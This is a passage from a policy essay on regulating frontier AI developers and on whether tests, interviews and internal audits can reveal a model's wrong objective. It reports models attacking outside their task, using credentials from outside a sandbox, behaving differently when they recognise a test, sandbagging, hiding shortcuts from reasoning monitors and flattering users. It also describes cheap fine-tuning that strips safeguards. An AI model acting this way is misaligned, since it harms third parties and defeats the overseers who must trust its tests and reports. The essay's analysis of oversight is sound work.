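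Supporters of this view prefer regulating companies rather than models because models change so quickly. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Caputo (2025) similarly warns that rules based on the growth of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, will weaken if developers rely more on other methods.

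Computing power is also harder to count than it looks. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for it. The model exceeds the threshold only if the operations used to generate the problems count. However, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, defends computing power as relatively easy to measure and strongly correlated with capability among models of the same type.

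Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next. An AI company can also make its existing products riskier, because it keeps running and changing its models. It might use a model with a wrong objective to train the next model or to watch for intruders, and a fault in one system would then spread to others. Reviewing each model separately could miss this, and it would miss dangers that lie outside any model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm.

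Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the alternative of regulating uses, at least for this kind of risk. A model may acquire a wrong objective during training, before anyone has used it, and users will seldom be able to detect the problem. They also warn against a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, because it would give developers a reason not to look for one.

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already treat related firms as one for some purposes in banking and labour law, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be easy to notice.

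### Regulating the technology as a whole

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose regulating more than the largest companies. They want rules for AI as a technology, starting at the research stage, in addition to any rules for particular uses. They argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because models acquire abilities that nobody programmed, work in ways nobody fully understands, cost little to copy and increasingly act on their own. Nobody can yet ensure that such systems respect human values while pursuing their goals. Because the benefits and dangers are both uncertain, the professors favour precaution, with oversight before harm occurs, lawsuits afterwards and international agreements.

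Arbel and colleagues begin with an experiment on a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. After researchers spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But a law that covered only billion-dollar companies would bind Meta and not someone who spent $200 to remove the safeguards. A law covering the whole technology could bind both, although enforcing it against everyone who can download a model would be far harder than supervising ten companies.

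### State laws and the European code

California passed a narrower law after the veto. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that these developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes human control, and how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to report a loss of control or unauthorised access that leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

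*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, dropping safety and liability provisions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that reduced the number of employees the law protects if they report dangers. That is a serious loss for a law based on disclosure, because employees may be the only people who know that a company's public account is wrong.

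*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this gap a mistake. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors might struggle to afford this. That may well benefit OpenAI, but its proposal addresses the stage at which its own agents did the damage.

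New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The EU has added duties about how developers organise themselves. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The provider must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which will be difficult to enforce. Naming a responsible manager is more useful because the regulator will know whom to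 question after an incident.

### The federal bills

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It sets a threshold for models and thresholds for companies. Each group below must also meet the duties of the groups above it.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
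|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developers | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
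| Very large frontier developers | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continually whether the precautions are adequate |

The bill directly addresses Leicht's objection about internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. Any loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt.

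Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining model and company thresholds a sensible intermediate step, but this approach keeps some of the weaknesses they describe. The framework only has to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a dangerous smaller model from the same company could fall outside it.

The outside organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model had expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the precautions would be adequate. If the chance were 3%, the expected harm would rise to $30 billion and the precautions would no longer be enough. This gives regulators the kind of trade-off that Leicht finds missing from product rules, but only for catastrophic risks. It also requires a probability that nobody yet knows how to estimate.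 The organisation would at least have a reason to be careful, because it could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequate.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Its drafters aimed this clause at laws such as SB 53 and RAISE.

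After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model-containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

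Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. FRONTIER also lets developers pay their auditors, so the more important difference is licensing, since Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

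The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before stopping a model. The court would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim does prefer Anthropic's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that conduct AI research.

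Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, and he promised to revise the clause overriding state laws (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Executive branch officials are considering a different arrangement, in which the industry would have its own regulatory body, supervised by the government. An essay in Lawfare proposes that the body's rules bind every frontier developer, and that developers be able to appeal to the supervising agency and then to federal court.

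### What rules for companies can miss

A developer can describe its tests honestly, carry them out as promised and still release a model with a wrong objective that the tests did not reveal. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its framework would find nothing wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to help governments and the public understand the risks. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but disclosure does not protect anyone from a danger the developer has also missed.

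Better management has a similar limit. It can prevent a company from skipping a test or ignoring a warning, but a chief risk officer sees the same test results as the engineers and would miss any fault the tests don't reveal. Supervising the whole company has one advantage over recalling a single model. Pandit worried that a provider could withdraw one model and move to another with the same fault. An inspector with access to the company's training methods could ask what the two models had in common.

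Thresholds leave out some developers. The following hypothetical companies have all kept their spending and revenue steady for three years, and the first three have each trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The last three columns show whether Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover each company, and whether SB 53 or FRONTIER would require it to publish a safety framework.

| Company | AI spending a year | Revenue a year | Ball and Ramakrishnan | SB 53 | FRONTIER |
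|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $20 billion | $30 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent laboratory with nothing for sale | $2 billion | $0 | Yes | No | No |
| Smaller developer | $400 million | $100 million | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up modifying an open model | $5 million | $1 million | No | No | No |

The most worrying omission is the laboratory that sells nothing. A revenue condition exempts it, even though it may be using a very capable model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending rule would cover it. Legislators could close the gap by removing the revenue condition for companies that spend enough.

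Start-ups are a harder case. Exempting small firms protects competition and saves regulators' time, but a small firm can start with a powerful model whose weights someone else has published. FRONTIER would make the original developer reassess the risks before publishing the weights, but its framework duties would not apply to every copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They say they have no very good answer, but recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. FRONTIER's thresholds could also become outdated, because officials could raise them but not lower them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, suggests defining frontier models by their capabilities instead, which would require regulators to measure those capabilities reliably.

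### How this differs from a ban

Rules for developers generally let a company build any system it can manage responsibly, whereas Cohen and colleagues would forbid sufficiently capable long-term planning agents no matter how well the company was run. FRONTIER's emergency orders come closest to a ban, but they are temporary and require evidence about a particular model. If a model hid a dangerous objective, the Secretary might have no such evidence until the model did something harmful.

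Nuclear-style licensing, at the strict end of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range, would narrow the gap because a regulator could refuse permission to build a system. A spending threshold would still miss a small company that managed to build a prohibited agent cheaply. A ban on the agent itself could cover that company if legislators could define the agent and officials could find it.

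## Can tests and inspection reveal a wrong objective before release?

Nearly every rule discussed so far relies on a test result at some point. An approval authority checks that a model passed, an insurer uses a failure rate to set its price, and an auditor confirms that the developer ran the tests it promised. None of them can act on a wrong objective that nobody has found, and tests can miss one even when the product does nothing to make testing harder.

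### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose a model fails with the same small probability *p* each time someone uses it. Testers who see no failures in *n* independent tests can be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*n*, using the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to self-driving cars. After a million tests without a failure, that bound is three in a million, so a model used a billion times a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

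Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is for the easier case, in which no deaths occur. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the American rate. Their fleet of a hundred cars would have to drive day and night for 400 years to cover that distance.

Common faults are much easier to find. A fault that appears in 1% of uses has a 95% chance of showing up within 300 tests. AI developers can also run many copies of a model at once, so they can test far faster than carmakers can road-test cars.

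The bound covers only failures that the testers would recognise. The clinic's scheduler could pass a million tests that measured only the missed-appointment rate. The bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use, which they are not if the model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result.

Suppose the model recognises a share *s* of the tests as tests and never fails in those. Then only the other *n*(1 − *s*) tests provide evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *s*)). The table applies this to a million tests without a failure.

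| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper bound on failures per million uses | Possible failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 96% | 40,000 | 75 | 75,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 100% | 0 | No bound | No bound |

More tests help as long as the model fails to recognise some of them. If it recognises them all, a billion clean tests are no better evidence than one. Testers also need to know *s* to calculate the bound, and they usually don't.

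### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in the laboratory.

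In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said in a notice of violation that Volkswagen's software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise the official laboratory test, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen had first blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars, which still emitted too much when California retested them. It admitted the deception after regulators refused to certify its next diesel models.

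The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, and the scandal made it urgent. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as the laboratory test, and the rule covered all new cars two years later. Legislators initially set the road limit at 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

Investigators caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring what the cars emitted in ordinary driving, with instruments that the cars' software could not influence. The same approach can work for AI in principle. Testers can try either to make tests indistinguishable from real work or to measure real work directly.

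However, Volkswagen's engineers had written the recognition software on purpose, so investigators could find it by reading the code. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating function in more than 400. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, just as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves under test. Inspectors then have no line of code to find, and no engineer knows about the behaviour.

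A language model can also recognize a test from far more clues than the position of a steering wheel. Any implausible detail in an invented company or simulated website may reveal the test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and that test environments therefore need realistic data and tool responses.

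A model can also mistake the real world for a test, and then its belief that it is being tested does not protect anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

### How often models suspect a test

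The highest published figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its makers intend. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs in an AISI cybersecurity simulation. The conditions may have differed, so the increase is only a rough guide to how fast recognition of evaluations is growing.

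A model might write that a task looks artificial and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines the record of each test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older Claude models.

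The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests and cover different kinds of recognition. Neither measures how much the model's behaviour changed. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of that change, not even whether awareness made the model behave better or worse.

### What a model says and what it does

A regulator might try to learn about a model's goals by asking it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The incident gave AISI an unusual opportunity to check whether asking a model about its goals works.

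In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 steps or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

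With about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the limits. But the model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Like Mythos 5, five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 refrained. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between words and actions.

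Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training gave Mythos 5 a strong bias towards finishing its task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. If the researchers are right, the objective was wrong in a familiar way, with too much weight on finishing the task and too little on the limits. However, they had no access to details of the training and describe their evidence for the cause as relatively indirect.

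The replay is a strong reason not to accept a model's answers as evidence of its objective. The fault was visible immediately when Mythos 5 attempted a long, difficult task, but an inspector who only interviewed the model would have heard the right answer and missed the fault.

### A hundred simulated cybersecurity tasks

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks with a permitted target and gave them to eight models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped, in the cases where they did.

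| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
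| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The bottom two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often. A regulator who saw only the scores would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

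A model that makes no attacks in testing could still make some in use. Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3% corresponds to about one run in 300. If AISI tested Opus 5.5 equally often and saw no attacks, the upper bound on its attack rate is about 1%. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same 100 tasks are not fully independent.

These tests found a serious fault, in one case in time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the 32% measures what the model attempted, not what it would have achieved with the filters on.

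A model's ability to recognise a test complicates even this result, because it can distort the test in either direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the replies from its tools were fabricated. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated might attack because it expects no one to be hurt, so the test would exaggerate the danger. The test would understate the danger if the model held back because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. One reason to do so is that in July Mythos 5 called its human target simulated.

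### A fall from 39% to 3.1%

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other files and systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the later models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.3% and 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

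Whether Mythos 5.2 improved or only got better at recognising tests depends heavily on how often recognition affects its behaviour. If it never broke the rules when it recognised a test, all its violations came from the other scenarios. With recognition in 43% of scenarios, the violation rate in the rest would be the overall 3.1% divided by 0.57, or 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. With recognition in 96%, the rate in the rest would be 78%, twice that of Mythos 5. With recognition in 92%, it would be 39%, the same as Mythos 5.

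This calculation cannot settle whether the improvement is real, because its recognition figures come from other tests and recognising a test may not prevent every violation. The 43% figure is the more relevant of the two because it counts only cases in which awareness seems to have affected a choice, and it favours real improvement. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

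Anthropic and AISI disagree about similar evidence from the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' restraint, while AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations may be partly right, but AISI's position is easier to defend because no one has yet published an experiment that distinguishes between them for these models.

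### Unannounced poor work and unspoken shortcuts

A wrong objective can also lead a model to do poor work without saying so, for example on safety research. Testers could check for this by giving the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research on making models more capable in the other. If the model completed 20% of the tasks in the safety version and 30% in the other, the description alone would have changed the result.

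A single test score cannot show whether a model is performing below its ability. If a model scores 20% on a hard set of tasks but 30% on equivalent tasks described differently, the lower score understates what it can do. Testers can make this comparison without inspecting the model's internal workings, but they need to know which two descriptions to compare, and the model must perform as well as it can on at least one of them.

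Developers increasingly use AI in safety research, so a model that does this work badly could weaken the tests for its successors.

Many testers also rely on a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. AISI could hardly have analysed the July incident without it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that a training run had accidentally subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

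Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating far less. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. A law that punished developers whenever a model's reasoning contained a bad intention could also push them to train the model to stop stating the intention without removing it.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers never penalise it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at completing tasks without writing its reasoning down, and at controlling what it writes. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Google DeepMind has said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. The same paper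 proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. Regulators could then see the decline before it was complete.

### Looking for the objective inside the model

If a model's behaviour and words can both mislead, an inspector might examine its internal workings instead. Researchers have full access to the numbers that make up a model, but they understand only part of what those numbers do.

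In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that its users would not want, then asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 quirks for these reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They taught the model about the quirks through made-up documents and trained it to exploit most of them. The model then also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

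Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective within the three days allowed. They talked to the model, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can often label. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

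The result is encouraging, and it supports giving official inspectors more than customer access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the quirks. If a model acquired a wrong objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. Because every team examined the same faulty model, the exercise also could not show how often auditors would flag a harmless one as faulty.

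An audit's usefulness depends on both how often it misses dangerous models and how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose that 5% of models have a dangerous objective, and that an audit catches 75% of those but also flags 10% of harmless models. A clean audit would reduce the chance of a dangerous objective from 5% to about 1.4%. A flagged model would have a 28% chance of being dangerous. That would justify a closer look, but a developer could reasonably object to a permanent ban on that evidence alone.

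AI can make such audits cheaper. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave Marks and colleagues' model to AI investigators. They identified the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations, and combining many investigations raised this to 42%. The AI investigators did worse than the three successful human teams, but a developer could run them on every new version of a model.

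UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a later auditing game, from December 2025, that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. One team prepared five models, some harmless and some that underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell them apart. Further training on correct answers consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which led to false alarms.

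Internal inspection of real products has also had mixed success. Anthropic had seen part of the fault before the July incident. It had found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, and readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressions. Yet Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8.

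The gap may come from the choice of tests, since long cybersecurity tasks were only a small part of Anthropic's assessment. Either way, the inspection detected a tendency but did not show how strong it would be in the setting where it mattered. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by the incidents.

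Independent inspectors often see less than the developer does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for the independent evaluation group METR, assesses the company's argument. The reviewers worked only from the report itself, so they had to rely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could also veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. The reviewers expect better access in future.

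### Evidence that could settle the question

The best way to tell whether a model has improved or is only recognizing tests is to change its awareness of the test while keeping the task the same. If Mythos 5.2 has really improved, its violation rate in the sandbox should stay near 3% when it does not suspect a test. If test recognition explains the lower rate, the rate should rise back towards 39%.

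In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell roughly 30-fold, according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, but the models often realised that they were being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the models' reasoning about whether the situation was a test. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it treated the situation as real. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

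In a more direct test, Anthropic researchers dampened the internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. Such experiments need a control, because interfering with a model's internals may make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. Researchers can compare the results with those from dampening a random pattern of activity by the same amount. A regulator could require developers to report a model's rate of violations with and without the recognition activity dampened, which would answer much of Cheema's complaint.

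Comparing a model's behaviour in tests it recognised with its behaviour in tests it did not would take less work but be less reliable, because the most obvious temptations may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. A model that behaved well in those cases and badly in subtler ones might have been responding to how obvious the temptation was rather than to being tested.

A developer could also secretly train a known wrong objective into a copy of its model and see whether its usual tests and auditors find it. If they missed it, a clean result on the real model would be weak evidence that its objective is right. The evidence would be stronger if they found it, though a planted fault might still be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

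The closest equivalent to Europe's road test is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring access for some staff. A developer could go further and publish the rate of a particular violation in tests and in a random sample of real tasks. Close agreement between the two rates would be good evidence that the tests were a fair sample of real tasks, at least for violations common enough to appear in both.

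Such a comparison still cannot rule out rare disasters, because the 3/*n* bound applies to real tasks too. It also requires people to use the model before they know whether it is safe. A diesel car that failed its road test released some extra pollution, but an AI agent that fails during real work may already have access to a company's computers.

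## Would a court treat a wrong objective as a product defect?

If tests miss a wrong objective and the system later hurts someone, the victim may sue under product liability law. The victim must then show that the product was defective, which strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require. A court will probably accept a wrong objective as a defect if the victim can point to a safer way of building the system. The claim is much harder to win if nobody knew a safer way, which is the situation that most worries Cohen and colleagues.

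### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like the fracture in the exploding Coca-Cola bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. A product may also be defective because its maker did not warn people about a danger they were unlikely to notice.

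Suppose the clinic's scheduler cancels the appointment of a woman who would have come, and an untreated infection then puts her in hospital. The lost appointment alone would seldom support a claim, because product liability typically covers physical injury and property damage. Even with the injury, she would struggle to prove a manufacturing defect, because the supplier delivered the software it intended to and her clinic's copy is the same as every other clinic's.

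A design-defect claim suits her better. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Patients surely do not expect booking software to cancel appointments they intend to keep. But this test works poorly for complicated products, because most people have no clear idea how safe they should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court confined the test to products that people can judge from everyday experience.

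She could also win under the risk-benefit test that most American courts use. Suppose each missed appointment wastes $100 of staff time, and one in 30 of the patients wrongly turned away suffers harm costing $5,000. For every 1,000 bookings, the scheduler prevents 60 missed appointments, which saves $6,000. It also turns away 90 patients who would have come, three of whom suffer harm, at a total cost of $15,000. The risks outweigh the benefits, so the design is defective.

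The 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a legal treatise that courts often consult, sets a stricter test. The victim must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the product's risks while keeping its benefits. Few courts have adopted this test, but the patient could meet it by proposing reminders, which would prevent 50 missed appointments and save $5,000. If reminders cost $1 per booking, the clinic would still be $4,000 better off, and nobody would lose an appointment.

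She could also argue that the supplier failed to warn the clinic that the scheduler might reach its target by cancelling bookings. A specific warning would have been useful and easy to give, provided the supplier knew of the danger or should have known. Developers of general-purpose models often know only that a model may behave unexpectedly, and a warning that general gives the customer little to act on.

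### Could a published specification serve as a blueprint?

Some AI developers publish a description of how their models should behave. A victim could argue that this description is the product's blueprint, and that a model has a manufacturing defect if it departs from it. The argument is attractive because a manufacturer is liable for such a defect however careful it was, and the victim does not have to propose a better design.

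The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI describes the company's published "Model Specifications" as setting requirements for its products. But none of the complaint's ten counts alleges a manufacturing defect. Whether a court would accept such a claim is unsettled.

There are good reasons to doubt that a court would treat a behaviour specification like a blueprint. A blueprint specifies what a factory should make, so an inspector can compare each product with it. A behaviour specification describes the results a developer hopes training will produce, which makes it more like a carmaker's promise of a quiet ride than a drawing of the engine. If every car is noisy, the usual complaint is about the design or the advertising. Treating the specification as a blueprint could also backfire, because developers could reduce their liability by publishing vaguer specifications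 or none at all.

Unlike advertising, however, these documents help guide training, and a specification may be the only written record of what the finished product was supposed to do. A court might therefore accept it as evidence of a design defect, or of what consumers could reasonably expect, without treating it as a blueprint.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A misspecified objective reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too flattering and too ready to agree. In a post quoted by the Florida Attorney General's Office, the company admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

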